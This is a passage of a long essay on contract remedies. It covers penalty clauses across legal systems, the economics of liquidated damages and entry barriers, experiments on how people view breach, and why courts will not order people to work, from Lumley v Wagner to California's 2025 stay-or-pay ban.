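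Some clauses still fail the new, wider test. In 2017 an English judge refused to enforce one in an agreement between the fashion company Vivienne Westwood and its landlord. The landlord had reduced the rent, and the clause restored the full rent retrospectively after any breach, however minor. Courts abroad disagree about the test. The High Court of Australia used similar reasoning in 2016 to uphold a bank's late-payment fees, but Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected the new test in 2020 and kept the older one, which is whether the sum was a genuine pre-estimate of loss.

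### Cancelling a penalty or reducing it

American law is closer to the 1915 test. For sales of goods, most states have adopted section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Liquidation or Limitation of Damages; Deposits*, allows an agreed sum only if it is reasonable given the expected or actual harm, the difficulty of proving loss, and the inconvenience of getting an adequate remedy another way. An unreasonably large sum is "void as a penalty". Section 356 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts* has a similar rule for contracts generally. According to the official comment in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a court might also strike out an unreasonably small sum as unconscionable.

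Because the rule refers to expected or actual harm, the party relying on the clause can defend the sum in two ways. Calleros (2004), in *Punitive Damages, Liquidated Damages, and Clauses Penale in Contract Actions*, explains that courts may enforce a sum that looked too high when the parties signed if the actual loss turns out to be just as high. Most courts will also enforce a sum that was a reasonable estimate at the time, even if the breach causes little or no loss. But a charge like ParkingEye's would be harder to defend under this rule than under the English one, because it was not based on an estimate of loss.

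Unlike English courts, French courts enforce penalty clauses, including ones meant to punish, but can reduce an excessive sum. Article 1231-5 of the Civil Code now lets judges do this and also raise a derisory sum, and the parties cannot exclude either power. German courts can reduce penalties too, but the UK Supreme Court noted that this power does not extend to commercial contracts. A German merchant who promises a penalty in the course of business therefore gets less help than a French one, and possibly less than an English one.

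Suppose the machine contract fixed 500 for non-delivery, and the buyer's loss was 50. An English court that found this to be a penalty would ignore the clause and award ordinary damages of 50. A French court might reduce the 500 to 100, which still gives the buyer twice the loss. In 1989 the English Court of Appeal tried to scale a penalty down instead of cancelling it, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this amounted to rewriting the contract. The English approach at least gives the stronger party a reason to be moderate, because a party that asks for too much may lose the whole clause, whereas in France it risks only a reduction.

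Either approach is simplest to apply when the party in breach has not yet paid. The English rule also covers deposits. In one case, a seller of land in Jamaica took a 25% deposit when 10% was customary, and lost the right to keep it. But the seller already held the money, so the buyer had to sue to recover it. Someone whose collateral a computer program has forfeited would have the same problem.

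### A penalty of 90 for the machine

Suppose the machine contract, with its price of 100, sets a sum of 90 for breach, and a third party again offers the seller 180. The seller would keep 90 if it breached and paid the agreed sum, but 100 if it delivered, so it would deliver. With ordinary damages of 50, it would have sold to the third party.

The machine now goes to the buyer, who values it less, unless the seller pays for a release. The seller would pay between 50 and 80, as if a court were ready to order delivery. Raising the agreed sum to 500 would not change this range, because a seller who can deliver will never pay more than 80 to avoid delivering.

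Edlin and Schwartz, in *Optimal Penalties in Contracts*, found it odd that when a loss is hard to measure, American courts may order the seller to perform but will not enforce a sum that the parties chose to achieve the same result. A large agreed sum would have avoided much of the supervision that worried Lord Hoffmann in the Sheffield case, but it would still have given the landlord leverage.

Goetz and Scott made the best-known defence of enforcement in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle* (1977). They noted that courts usually value goods at their market price, so a buyer with an unusual need for the machine might recover only 20 of the 50 it loses. An agreed sum insures the buyer against the rest, and the seller may be the cheapest insurer because it can also take care not to breach. A court that compares the agreed sum with the loss the buyer can prove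 may mistake this insurance for a punishment. Goetz and Scott also argued that even a true penalty need not lead to waste, because the parties can renegotiate it and share the gain. They thought courts should check whether the bargaining was fair but not review the amount.

The insurance argument supports a sum of 50 but not one of 90, since few people pay to insure something for more than it is worth to them. One better reason for a higher sum is that, as Calleros suggested, a seller can use a penalty to signal that it will perform, and charge more for the assurance. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two new sellers whose records it cannot check. One fails to deliver once in a hundred deals, the other once in five. Offering 90 instead of 50 costs the reliable seller an average of 0.4 per deal and the unreliable one 8, so the reliable seller can make an offer that is expensive for the other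 to copy. This is the kind of commitment Schelling had in mind, but the signal is worthless if the court refuses to enforce the 90.

Edlin and Schwartz gave another reason, which concerns investment. In their example, American Airlines orders 100 aircraft from Boeing but may need 50 or 150. Boeing can invest in equipment that cuts the cost of each aircraft by $100,000. If American needs 150, the two must negotiate over the extra 50, and Boeing has to share the $5 million that its investment saves on them. If American needs only 50, ordinary damages don't make up for this, so Boeing invests too little. A large penalty for taking fewer than 100 changes this, because American then has to pay for a release when demand is low, and Boeing's share of that bargain balances what it expects to give up when demand is high.

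These arguments assume that people know what they are agreeing to and that renegotiation works. On the first point, Goetz and Scott quoted an older textbook's observation that people are too sure they can keep their promises, and so agree to extravagant consequences if they fail. A penalty does the most harm when the seller has no choice. A seller with a better offer can deliver the machine and avoid paying the 500, but a seller whose workshop has flooded may have to pay it all, unless the law excuses the failure. A party that would profit from a breach may also try to cause one, or do little to prevent it.

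Fraud and duress rules would not cover most of these problems, because a person can be overconfident even when nobody has cheated or threatened them. But the problems are much less serious between companies with good lawyers. The case for enforcing Makdessi's clauses is therefore considerably stronger than for enforcing Beavis's charge, and judges can take account of the difference if the rule lets them consider how the parties negotiated. Clauses that make employees repay the cost of their training if they leave raise the same concern about bargaining power.

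### When a newcomer pays the penalty

In *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how a penalty that suits both parties can harm someone else. In their model, an existing supplier can make a product for 1/2, and a buyer values it at 1. A newcomer may enter the market later. Its cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and neither the supplier nor the buyer knows it when they sign their contract.

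If the buyer and the existing supplier sign nothing, the newcomer enters whenever its cost is below 1/2, so the probability of entry is 1/2. If it enters, competition brings the price down to about 1/2. If it stays out, the existing supplier charges 1. The buyer therefore has an even chance of gaining 1/2 or nothing, for an average gain of 1/4.

Now the supplier offers a contract at a price of 3/4, with a penalty of 1/2 if the buyer goes elsewhere. The buyer is willing to sign because this guarantees a gain of 1/4. A buyer who switches to a newcomer has to pay the penalty, so the newcomer can charge at most 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 without leaving the buyer worse off than under the contract. Only a newcomer with costs below 1/4 can make a profit at that price, so the probability of entry falls to 1/4.

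Ordinary damages would not have this effect. The supplier's lost profit is the price less its cost, or 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. With damages of 1/4, a newcomer could charge up to 1/2 and would enter just as often as if there were no contract. Edlin and Schwartz describe the extra 1/4 in the penalty as a tax on entry. The average gains are as follows:

| | No contract | Damages of 1/4 | Penalty of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
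| Probability of entry | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Buyer's gain | 8/32 | 8/32 | 8/32 |
| Existing supplier's gain | 8/32 | 8/32 | 10/32 |
| Newcomer's gain | 4/32 | 4/32 | 1/32 |
| Total | 20/32 | 20/32 | 19/32 |

The penalty costs the newcomer 3/32 on average. The existing supplier gets 2/32 of this, and the other 1/32 is lost because the supplier sometimes makes the product when the newcomer could have made it more cheaply. The buyer has no reason to object, so a court that asks only whether the two parties bargained fairly will miss the harm.

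The result depends on the penalty staying in place. Suppose the newcomer's cost is 0.4, too high for it to enter. If the supplier agreed to reduce the penalty from 0.5 to 0.3, the newcomer could sell for 0.45. The buyer would still pay 0.75 in all, the supplier would receive 0.3 instead of the 0.25 profit it would make by selling to the buyer itself, and the newcomer would make 0.05. Kathryn Spier and Michael Whinston showed in 1995 that costless renegotiation can remove the advantage of a high penalty in this way. But they found that a supplier who can invest to cut its costs may then invest too much. This increases the profit it loses if the buyer switches, which discourages entry even when the contract provides only for ordinary damages.

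Edlin and Schwartz concluded that the size of an agreed sum is a poor guide to whether courts should enforce it, because the same figure can encourage useful investment or keep out a competitor. They would have courts enforce penalties unless the clause is unconscionable or restrains trade. This relies heavily on competition law, which in Britain would now prohibit the promise that Dunlop enforced in 1915, not to sell below the list price.

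A company with a three-year cloud computing contract, for example, may find a cheaper provider after a year, but the new provider's price will have to be low enough to cover any charge for leaving. The European Union's Data Act, a 2023 regulation, is meant to make switching easier, and its ban on switching charges takes full effect on 12 January 2027. But in mid-2026 the Council of the EU was considering a draft amendment that would expressly allow "proportionate" penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the draft as a compromise that could still change. The current Act mentions such penalties only in its introductory recitals, so the amendment would give providers a firmer basis for charging them.

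Much would depend on what the penalty has to be proportionate to. A provider that gave a discount for a three-year commitment has a good reason to recover it from a customer who leaves after one year. A charge limited to the provider's lost profit would have the same effect as the damages of 1/4 in Aghion and Bolton's example, while a higher charge would fall partly on the new provider. According to Greenberg Traurig, the draft also does not specify how a penalty relates to the fees otherwise owed when a switch ends the contract. If a provider could collect both in full, leaving might cost the customer more than staying.

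## Experiments on how people treat the option to break a contract

A customer whose cloud contract sets a fixed charge for leaving early knows what leaving will cost, and may also infer from the charge that leaving is allowed. Markovits and Schwartz argued that commercial contracts give a choice between performing and paying even without such a clause, and Shiffrin disagreed. Since the late 2000s, researchers have tested how ordinary people view the option to break a contract, mostly by asking them about imaginary contracts and sometimes by letting them break small real ones.

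### Greed, fear and carelessness

*Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron, 2009) reports three studies that used web questionnaires. Participants read about broken contracts and answered legal, financial and moral questions about each one.

In the first study, a contractor broke a contract either to make more money or to avoid losing money. Participants were more punitive when the motive looked like greed. Under the simple theory of efficient breach, the motive doesn't matter, because the victim receives the same damages either way.

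The second study varied when the parties discussed damages. Participants were less punitive when they set the damages before the breach than after it. The third compared two victims with identical losses, one caused by a deliberate breach and the other by somebody's carelessness outside any contract. Participants were harsher on the person who broke the contract. Common-law courts, by contrast, ordinarily award the same damages for deliberate and accidental breaches.

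Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2010), in *Breach Is For Suckers*, suggested that people often see a breach as exploitation, in which one side takes advantage of the other's cooperation. If so, a victim could receive full compensation and still feel cheated. But respondents face no consequences for judging a hypothetical contractor harshly, so the questionnaires are better evidence of what people disapprove of than of what they would do.

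### What a named price changes

In *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* (2010), Wilkinson-Ryan next asked participants for the smallest financial incentive that would get them to break a hypothetical contract. Some read a contract with a liquidated damages clause, while others read the same scenario with damages determined by "the law of contracts." Participants whose contract contained the clause were more willing to breach.

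Wilkinson-Ryan's explanation was that people rely on shared norms, such as keeping promises, when their obligations to each other are informal or vague, but behave more strategically once they have agreed on a sanction. The parties never discussed the legal rule on damages, but they agreed to the clause, so someone who pays under it can feel that they have respected the deal. The 2009 study on timing fits this account.

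These results suggest that most people do not start out seeing a contract as a choice between performing and paying, but that stating a sum for breach leads some of them to see it that way. An agreed sum meant to make performance more likely may therefore make it less likely. Suppose the machine contract sets a sum of 50, exactly what a court would award. In theory, the clause should make no difference to a seller with a better offer. But if Wilkinson-Ryan is right, the seller will be somewhat more willing to take the offer, and a buyer who really needs the machine might do better to leave a modest sum out of the contract. The clause also lets the seller know in advance how much they would have to pay, which could make a cautious seller readier to breach for purely financial reasons.

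People's willingness to break a contract also depends on the type of contract. *Are All Contractual Obligations Created Equal?* (Feldman and Teichman 2011) reports three experimental surveys in which moral commitments and social norms, not just the price of a breach, influenced people's decisions to perform. Participants felt less bound by standard forms than by negotiated contracts, and less bound by ambiguous terms. A customer who clicked through a cloud provider's terms may therefore have few scruples about leaving early, whether or not the terms include a charge for doing so.

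Learning about the law, like reading a contract clause, can change how people view breach. Wilkinson-Ryan, Hoffman and Campbell (2023), in *Expecting Specific Performance*, found that ordinary people expect courts to give them exactly what they bargained for, even in the many kinds of deal where courts normally award money. Many held this belief loosely, and a brief mention that courts sometimes award damages made participants less likely to expect a court to order performance. In a follow-up experiment, participants were more interested in efficient breach when they knew money damages were possible.

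Some people may therefore keep their contracts partly because they are wrong about the law, and a better-informed party could exploit that mistake. Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues cite a survey of workers who had promised not to join a competitor. Their beliefs about whether a court would enforce the promise strongly predicted whether they would turn down a competitor's offer, and so did a reminder from the employer.

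Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, but Wilkinson-Ryan (2015), in *Incentives to Breach*, also had participants play a version of the trust game, in which one player hands over money and depends on the other to share the proceeds. She offered them increasing payouts to break a deal with an anonymous partner. Under the simple theory, any offer above the cost of breaching should be enough, but participants generally wanted a substantial premium.

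### Blocking a better offer in Jena and Bonn

Depoorter and Tontrup (2012), in *How Law Frames Moral Intuitions*, studied the person who has to decide whether to let a partner out of a contract. They recruited 166 people in the German cities of Jena and Bonn, including students and employees, and had them sign contracts that were valid under German law. Each pair agreed to move sliders on a computer screen to the exact midpoint. If the two partners got 120 right in ten minutes, they earned €10, which they would normally split equally.

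While one partner was working, the other received an outside offer of €15 for a smaller job. Anyone who took it had to pay the abandoned partner €5, and so kept €10 instead of earning €5. The abandoned partner got a guaranteed €5 instead of €5 that depended on finishing the sliders. Only 11 partners turned the offer down. Depoorter and Tontrup excluded their pairs, which left 36 pairs in each of two groups.

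In both groups, the abandoned partner could stop the breach by having the outside offer withdrawn. In one group, the contract also stated a legal right to performance, and using it had the same financial effect. Of the 36 partners with this right, 17 blocked the breach, all by using the right, compared with 8 of the 36 without it. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because the article's statistical test uses six people instead of eight for the group without the right. Chance alone would produce such a large gap about 1% of the time if the correct number is six, and nearly 5% if it is eight.

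Afterwards, each person could give the other up to €1 but could not keep any of it, so a small gift was a free way to show displeasure. After a breach, abandoned partners with the legal right gave an average of 37 cents, compared with 60 cents for those without it. When Depoorter and Tontrup asked the 17 who had used the right why they did so, 15 said that contracts should be fulfilled. The people who had taken the outside offer disagreed. They gave 86 cents to a partner who let them go but only 22 cents to one who did not. In the group with the legal right, only 9 of the 36 had expected their partner to block them.

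Depoorter and Tontrup concluded that a right to performance makes a breach seem more immoral, and so makes releases harder to negotiate. If they are right, specific performance has a drawback that the Coase theorem leaves out, because people may refuse a deal that would benefit them. But the experiment did not allow any negotiation. The abandoned partner could take the €5 or block the breach, but could not ask for a share of the extra money. Blocking also had only a small downside, the risk of not finishing the sliders, and people with the legal right had two ways to block instead of one.

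The evidence better supports the conclusion that people's resentment of a breach depends partly on the rights they think they have. This weakens any argument that courts should order performance because the public finds breach immoral, since the public might find it less immoral under a different legal rule.

### Gain and loss in Bologna

Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues let people bargain in *Unbundling Efficient Breach* (2017). Their 158 participants, mostly students, played 18 rounds in a Bologna laboratory, each round with a new anonymous partner. In every round, a seller had to supply a good to a buyer for 90. The good cost 80 to make and the buyer valued it at 100, so each stood to gain 10. In six of the rounds the seller's cost then rose to 110, in another six a third party offered the seller 110, and in the rest nothing changed. About half the participants played a mirror-image version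 in which the change affected the buyer, with similar results.

The buyer could insist on performance, so the seller had to negotiate a release, with at most three offers between them. If K is the price of the release, the two earned the following:

| | Seller performs | Buyer accepts K |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost rises to 110 | Seller −20, buyer 10 | Seller −K, buyer K |
| Third party offers 110 | Seller 10, buyer 10 | Seller 30 − K, buyer K |

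In both situations, cancelling the contract adds 10 to the total, and any K from 10 to 20 leaves neither side worse off than performance would. A buyer who cared only about money would accept 11 either way.

People on the receiving end of a breach got an average of 12.0 when the other side was avoiding a loss and 13.2 when it was pursuing a gain, which is 20% and 32% more than they would have had from performance. The motive did not significantly affect how often the two sides agreed, with about 74% of negotiations succeeding after a loss and 72% after a better offer. The difference in price took time to appear and was not statistically significant the first time participants met each situation.

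Some critics of damages argue that people dislike breach because courts rarely compensate victims in full. Bigoni and colleagues pointed out that if this were the whole explanation, the reason for a breach should not affect how much people dislike it.

The researchers found a better explanation in people's dislike of unequal outcomes. A seller who is avoiding a loss and pays 12 ends up with −12 while the buyer has 12, so a higher price only widens the gap. A seller with a better offer has 30 to share, and the two come out equal at 15. A separate task, in which participants divided money with a stranger, identified those who disliked inequality. These participants accepted 22% of offers of 10 or less when the seller was avoiding a loss, but only 8% when the seller was pursuing a gain. They may have been less offended by greed than the 2009 questionnaires suggest, and more interested in sharing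 a windfall.

Bigoni and colleagues suggested that courts might prefer damages when someone breaches to avoid a loss, and specific performance or disgorgement when someone breaches for gain. *Opportunistic Breach of Contract* (Parisi, Porat and Bix, 2024) likewise criticised economists for treating all efficient breaches alike. The experiment is weak support for changing the law, because the average payments differed by an amount worth six cents and the participants played under specific performance only. Bigoni and colleagues have since registered a follow-up experiment that includes a damages remedy. Courts would also have to work out why a company broke its contract, and companies often have both motives.

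The failed negotiations are more relevant to the choice of remedy. More than a quarter broke down, although both sides could have gained and nobody had a lawyer to pay. This supports the traditional worry that specific performance will sometimes force people to carry out wasteful contracts. The success rate rose with practice, from 59% the first time participants faced one of these changes to 81% the last time. But Lewinsohn-Zamir (2012), in *The Questionable Efficiency of the Efficient-Breach Doctrine*, reported two experiments suggesting that courts systematically award too little in damages, which would encourage breaches that leave the parties worse off overall. She thought economists had overestimated the danger of failed bargaining by comparison.

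### Larger stakes

People sometimes pass up a profitable breach even when a great deal of money is involved. For example, some borrowers avoid strategic default, which means stopping payment on a mortgage one can still afford. Seiler (2016), in *Do Liquidated Damages Clauses Affect Strategic Mortgage Default Morality?*, cites studies in which 80% to 90% of the public considered it immoral. Wilkinson-Ryan gave mortgages as an example of contracts that people keep for moral reasons even when they could profit by breaking them. Moral scruples are probably only part of the explanation, since borrowers may also keep paying to stay in their homes and protect their credit ratings.

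The experiments involved individuals, and companies may behave differently. A company's managers answer to its owners and can ask a lawyer what a breach will cost. They are also much more likely than a student in Bologna to know that courts usually award damages. Markovits and Schwartz's claim about commercial contracts could therefore be right even if most people would reject it for their own contracts.

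Evidence from business practice does not clearly support their claim. Bigoni and colleagues cite the law professor Stewart Macaulay's observation that companies in long-term relationships are less likely to use efficient breach. They also quote the official commentary on the Uniform Commercial Code, which says that merchants want actual performance, not merely "a promise plus the right to win a lawsuit". A company that depends on repeat business has good reason to perform its contracts whatever its managers think of promises, so its conduct reveals little about how its managers understand them.

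The terms that companies write are more informative. Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues cite a 2021 study of merger and acquisition contracts, which found that between 85% and 90% each year named specific performance as the preferred remedy. These companies had expert lawyers and chose not to rely on damages. But sales of whole companies are unusual, because a court would struggle to value the loss from a breach. Most of the contracts in Eisenberg and Miller's broader sample had no specific performance clause.

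## Singers, farm workers and trainees: why courts do not order people to work

A court may well order specific performance of a merger agreement if the two companies wrote that remedy into it, but no English or American court will order a person to do a job, however clearly that person promised to do it. At most, a court will stop someone from doing the job for anyone else. The leading case on that power concerned an opera singer.

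Johanna Wagner, a German soprano and niece of the composer Richard Wagner, agreed in 1851 to sing at Her Majesty's Theatre in London for three months the following spring. The Spectator printed the terms in April 1852. She was to sing twice a week, and no other singer could take her six parts during the engagement. The manager, Benjamin Lumley, had to pay her even if he could not stage the operas. She also promised not to sing anywhere else in those months without his consent. Then Frederick Gye, who managed the rival opera house at Covent Garden, offered her more money.

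Lumley asked the Court of Chancery to stop Wagner from singing for Gye. According to e-lawresources' *Lumley v Wagner (1852) 42 ER 687 High Court of Chancery*, she replied that this would amount to specific performance, which was not available for a contract like hers. The Lord Chancellor, Lord St Leonards, agreed that he could not make her sing, but he could enforce her promise not to sing elsewhere, using an order that lawyers call a negative injunction. He accepted that the order might "possibly cause her to fulfil her engagement", and saw nothing wrong with that.

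Despite the order, Wagner performed for neither manager that season. Lumley also sued Gye for luring her away. The judges held in 1853 that someone who knowingly persuades another person to break a contract can be liable, although a jury later found in Gye's favour. Waddams (2009), in *Johanna Wagner and the rival opera houses*, notes that lawyers have always regarded the two cases as fundamental to English private law.

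### When an injunction becomes an order to work

If a person has only one way to earn a living, forbidding them to do it for anyone else comes close to ordering them back to work. English judges therefore kept the Wagner decision narrow. In *Whitwood Chemical Co v Hardman* (1891), a manager had promised to give a company the whole of his time. The Court of Appeal refused to treat this as a promise not to work for others, and one judge called the Wagner case an anomaly. Even when a contract expressly includes such a promise, courts will not enforce it if the person would have to choose between returning to the employer and starving.

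In *Warner Bros v Nelson* (1937), the court had to decide what counts as such a choice. Mrs Nelson, better known as Bette Davis, had left Hollywood in the middle of her contract to make a film in England. Her contract barred her from any other occupation. The judge would not enforce that, but he stopped her from acting in films or on stage for others for up to three years, and she went back to Warner. He reasoned that she could earn a living, though a poorer one, from other work, so she might be "tempted" to return but would not be "driven" to.

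Later judges doubted that a performer has this choice. In 1968 the pop group the Troggs fell out with their manager, who asked a court to stop them from hiring another. The judge refused because the group could not work without a manager, so the injunction would in effect have forced them to keep the old one. The Court of Appeal took the same approach in *Warren v Mendy* (1989), a case about the boxer Nigel Benn, and called the reasoning about Davis unrealistic. A boxer's career is short and his skill fades if he doesn't use it, so the prospect of two or three years out of the ring would compel him as effectively as a direct order. The later cases are more convincing because most people could find some other job, so the 1937 test would protect almost nobody.

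A 1992 British statute forbids courts to compel an employee to work, whether by specific performance or by an injunction. California also bars employers from enforcing a personal services contract against an employee for more than seven years. Another of Warner's actresses, Olivia de Havilland, used this limit to get out of her contract in 1944.

### Fifteen dollars in advance

The American law on forced work comes from cases about people who lacked the lawyers and other job offers that opera singers and film stars have. On 26 December 1907 Alonzo Bailey, a black farm worker in Alabama, signed a contract to work for the Riverside Company for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15, to be recovered by paying him only $10.75 a month. Such advances were common in southern farm contracts, according to *Peonage Cases*. Bailey worked through January and a few days of February, then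 left without repaying the money.

Ordinarily the company could only have sued him for its loss. But an Alabama statute made it a crime to take an advance on a labour contract with intent to defraud the employer. Prosecutors had found intent hard to prove, so in 1903 the legislature amended the statute. If a worker left without just cause and did not repay the advance, that alone was now enough evidence of fraud. Alabama's courts also barred defendants from testifying about what they had privately intended. The jury convicted Bailey, and the judge fined him $30 plus costs. Because he could not pay, he faced 136 days of hard labour, 116 of them for the costs. At his old wage, he would have earned about $54 in that time.

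The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in January 1911 by seven votes to two. Justice Charles Evans Hughes, whose opinion is on FindLaw, looked at how the statute worked in practice. Workers could avoid punishment by working off the advance or repaying it, so a worker without money had to work or go to prison, whatever he had intended when he signed. Hughes concluded that Alabama was using the criminal law to make people work for their creditors. This is peonage, which a federal statute of 1867 prohibits under the Thirteenth Amendment, the constitutional ban on slavery and involuntary servitude.

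Hughes reasoned that Bailey's agreement to do the work made no difference, because otherwise employers could get around the Constitution by paying advances. A worker who breaks a contract owes compensation for the loss, "but not … enforced labor". The amendment allows forced labour as a punishment for crime, but Hughes held that a state cannot use this exception by making it a crime to stop working.

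Holmes, one of the two dissenters, had earlier described the duty to keep a contract as a prediction that one must pay damages if one breaks it. But in his dissent he wrote that breaking a contract without excuse is "wrong conduct, even if the contract is for labor". He thought a fine merely gave the worker another reason to do right. He argued that the state should ban unfair contracts, but he saw no reason why it should not help to enforce fair ones.

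Holmes's argument works better for people who can pay a fine than for people like Bailey, who had to work it off. In a second Alabama case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), Ed Rivers owed $58.75 in fines and costs for petty theft. Reynolds paid it, and in return Rivers agreed to work for him for nearly ten months at $6 a month. When Rivers left early, a court convicted him of breaking that contract and fined him one cent, plus $87.05 in costs. Another employer paid, and Rivers now had to work for him for more than fourteen months. The Supreme Court held that this too was peonage, which it defined as compulsory service based on the worker's debt to the master (opinion on FindLaw). This time Holmes agreed. He thought that impulsive people would accept almost anything to escape an immediate hardship, and that Alabama's laws inevitably led to ever longer contracts.

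Georgia and Florida kept statutes like the one used against Bailey until the Supreme Court struck them down in 1942 and 1944. In the Florida case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a worker's main defence against bad pay and conditions is "the right to change employers".

### Ten thousand prosecutions a year

The best evidence on full enforcement comes from Britain, where it was a crime until 1875 for a worker to break an employment contract. The Master and Servant Acts grew out of medieval labour laws, which Parliament extended to new industries. Under an Act of 1823, magistrates could sentence a worker to up to three months' hard labour. An employer who broke the same contract faced only a claim for money.

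Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, used yearly records of prosecutions in the districts of England and Wales from 1858 to 1875, when there were around 10,000 a year. To see what drove the prosecutions, they looked at changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal, which made workers in those industries more or less valuable. When prices rose, prosecutions rose in the districts that produced those goods. Workers had most reason to leave for a better offer at these times, and employers had most reason to stop them.

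After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose more in counties where there had been many prosecutions than in counties where there had been few. Wages also began to follow changes in demand more closely.

Naidu and Yuchtman interpreted this as the end of a kind of insurance. Suppose the market wage is equally likely to be 20 shillings in a bad year or 30 in a good one. A worker who fears bad years may prefer a steady 24, even though the average is 25. But the employer loses 4 in each bad year and can only make it back if the worker stays in the good years, when others are paying 30. If workers are free to leave, employers will not offer the steady wage. The threat of prosecution made the offer possible. Without it, wages would be higher on average but less stable, which matches the data.

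This is some of the best support for the view that workers can gain from being tightly bound. But the evidence also fits a simpler explanation. If employers had used prosecution to hold down the wages of people with few alternatives, wages would also have risen after 1875 and followed demand more closely. British trade unions campaigned against the Acts for years, which is hard to explain if most workers thought the insurance was worth the threat of prosecution.

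The link between booms and prosecutions is also less certain than it first appeared. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced all the original regression tables and then varied the method. The results held up in half of their checks. The results were weaker when the researchers allowed each region to have its own good and bad years, and when they compared Master and Servant prosecutions with prosecutions for other offences, so a boom may partly have brought more cases of every kind to court. The comparison with other offences does not bear on the wage increases after 1875.

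### Do the usual reasons justify the rule?

The risk that forced work will be done badly explains why few employers would want a court to order it, but not why courts should refuse an employer who does. Lawyers often defend the rule by citing this risk. A singer under court order can perform badly on purpose, and no judge could prove it. But an employer who expects bad work need not ask for an order, and British employers would hardly have prosecuted 10,000 workers a year if compelled labour had been worthless to them.

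The difficulty of supervision, which concerned Lord Hoffmann in the Sheffield supermarket case, is a weak objection for the same reason. A court would struggle to judge the quality of Wagner's singing, but Bailey's employer supervised his work, so Alabama's courts only had to establish that he had left without repaying the money. Full enforcement of labour contracts can be effective and require little work from the courts, so the case against it has to be based on its effect on the worker.

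John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument of this kind in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should generally leave people free to make their own choices, even bad ones, but should not let them sell themselves into slavery, because nobody can claim to be "free not to be free". He argued that we respect a person's choices for the sake of their freedom, and a sale into slavery ends that freedom for good.

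A three-month engagement at the opera is very far from slavery. People give up some freedom in every contract, so Mill needs a way to decide when a person has given up too much. He had offered one in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), where he argued that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but much less so when they decide now, irrevocably, what will be good for them in the distant future. By that test, the length of a contract and the chance to get out of it matter most. This test supports California's seven-year limit better than a complete ban on ordering people to work.

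Anthony Kronman, an American law professor, tried to justify the complete ban on ordering people to work in *Paternalism and the Law of Contracts* (1983). He distinguished disappointment from regret. A singer is disappointed if the theatre is draughty and the audiences are small, because the job has not given her what she wanted. She feels regret if she has lost all wish to perform and wants to become a nun, because her goals have changed. If a court then makes her sing, it forces her to live by values she no longer holds. Kronman thought that people need to be able to break with their past, and that the law should protect this ability even if they sign it away. An award of damages lets the singer leave, though she has to pay for breaking the contract.

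Kronman's argument explains why the law treats personal work differently from the delivery of a machine, and why it protects companies less, since a company has no personal values to outgrow. But most people who leave a job are not changing their lives. Wagner had no regrets about opera and wanted to sing it for more money. Kronman can reply that a court would struggle to tell these motives apart, and that a wrong guess would do serious harm. His argument also assumes that people can afford the damages. A worker who owes more than a year's wages is hardly free to leave, even if no court will order them to stay.

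Justice Jackson's point about changing employers seems a better test of the rule, because it does not depend on why the worker wants to leave. An employer whose workers cannot leave can hold them up by cutting their pay or lengthening their hours, and courts would struggle to detect every instance. The right to quit protects workers without their having to sue. It matters less for a star who has negotiated every detail, and Krawiec and Oman's objection to a blanket rule is most persuasive for such contracts.

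### What workers lose

A worker who is free to quit at any time can't easily make a believable promise to stay. After Bailey's case, an Alabama landowner who advanced $15 to a farmhand knew that a judgment against the farmhand would probably be worthless. Some landowners presumably lent less as a result, and workers who needed cash before the harvest would have suffered most. Holmes's dissent is partly persuasive here, because a ban on enforcement also affects honest borrowers.

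Training raises the same problem today. Suppose a course costs an employer 6,000 and makes a worker worth 4,000 a year more to any company in the trade. If the worker stays for two years at the old wage, the employer gets back 8,000, a profit of 2,000. But a competitor that has spent nothing on training can offer the worker a raise of almost 4,000 a year as soon as the course ends. An employer who foresees this may not offer the course. The worker could pay for it instead, but may not have 6,000 or be able to borrow it.

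A repayment clause can solve this without forcing anyone to stay. If the worker owes 6,000 when the course ends and the debt falls by 250 a month, it reaches zero after two years. A worker who leaves after one year pays 3,000. By then the employer has gained 4,000 from the training, so it still gains overall, and a competitor that wants the worker enough can cover the payment.

In a 2017 working paper, the economists Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks studied contracts of this type at a large American trucking company. Drivers who had signed them were less likely to quit after training, and the company earned more from training them. But the economists estimated that the contracts left drivers worse off than they would have been in the same job without one. Whether the drivers lost overall depends on whether the company would have trained them without the contracts.

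The clause can also be much harsher than the one in the example. If the worker owes the full 20,000 for leaving at any time before the end of the second year, the sum has little to do with the cost of the course, and the employer can treat the worker badly without losing them. A court might refuse to enforce the clause as a penalty, but only if the worker risks leaving and then defends the case.

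### Paying to leave

Stay-or-pay clauses charge employees for leaving before a set date. In 2022 BreAnn Scally, a dog groomer in California, sued the retailer PetSmart over one. PetSmart had advertised free training, but the contract required her to repay $5,000 for it, plus $500 for tools, if she left too soon. She alleged that much of the training consisted of grooming customers' dogs.

The general counsel of the federal labour board tried to restrict clauses that charge workers for leaving a job in 2024, but a successor withdrew the policy in February 2025, as Fisher Phillips' *California Legislature Passes Law Banning "Stay or Pay" Provisions* recounts. California then passed a ban, AB 692, in October 2025. The state already refused to enforce workers' promises not to join a competitor after leaving, and the new law treats a charge for leaving as a similar restraint.

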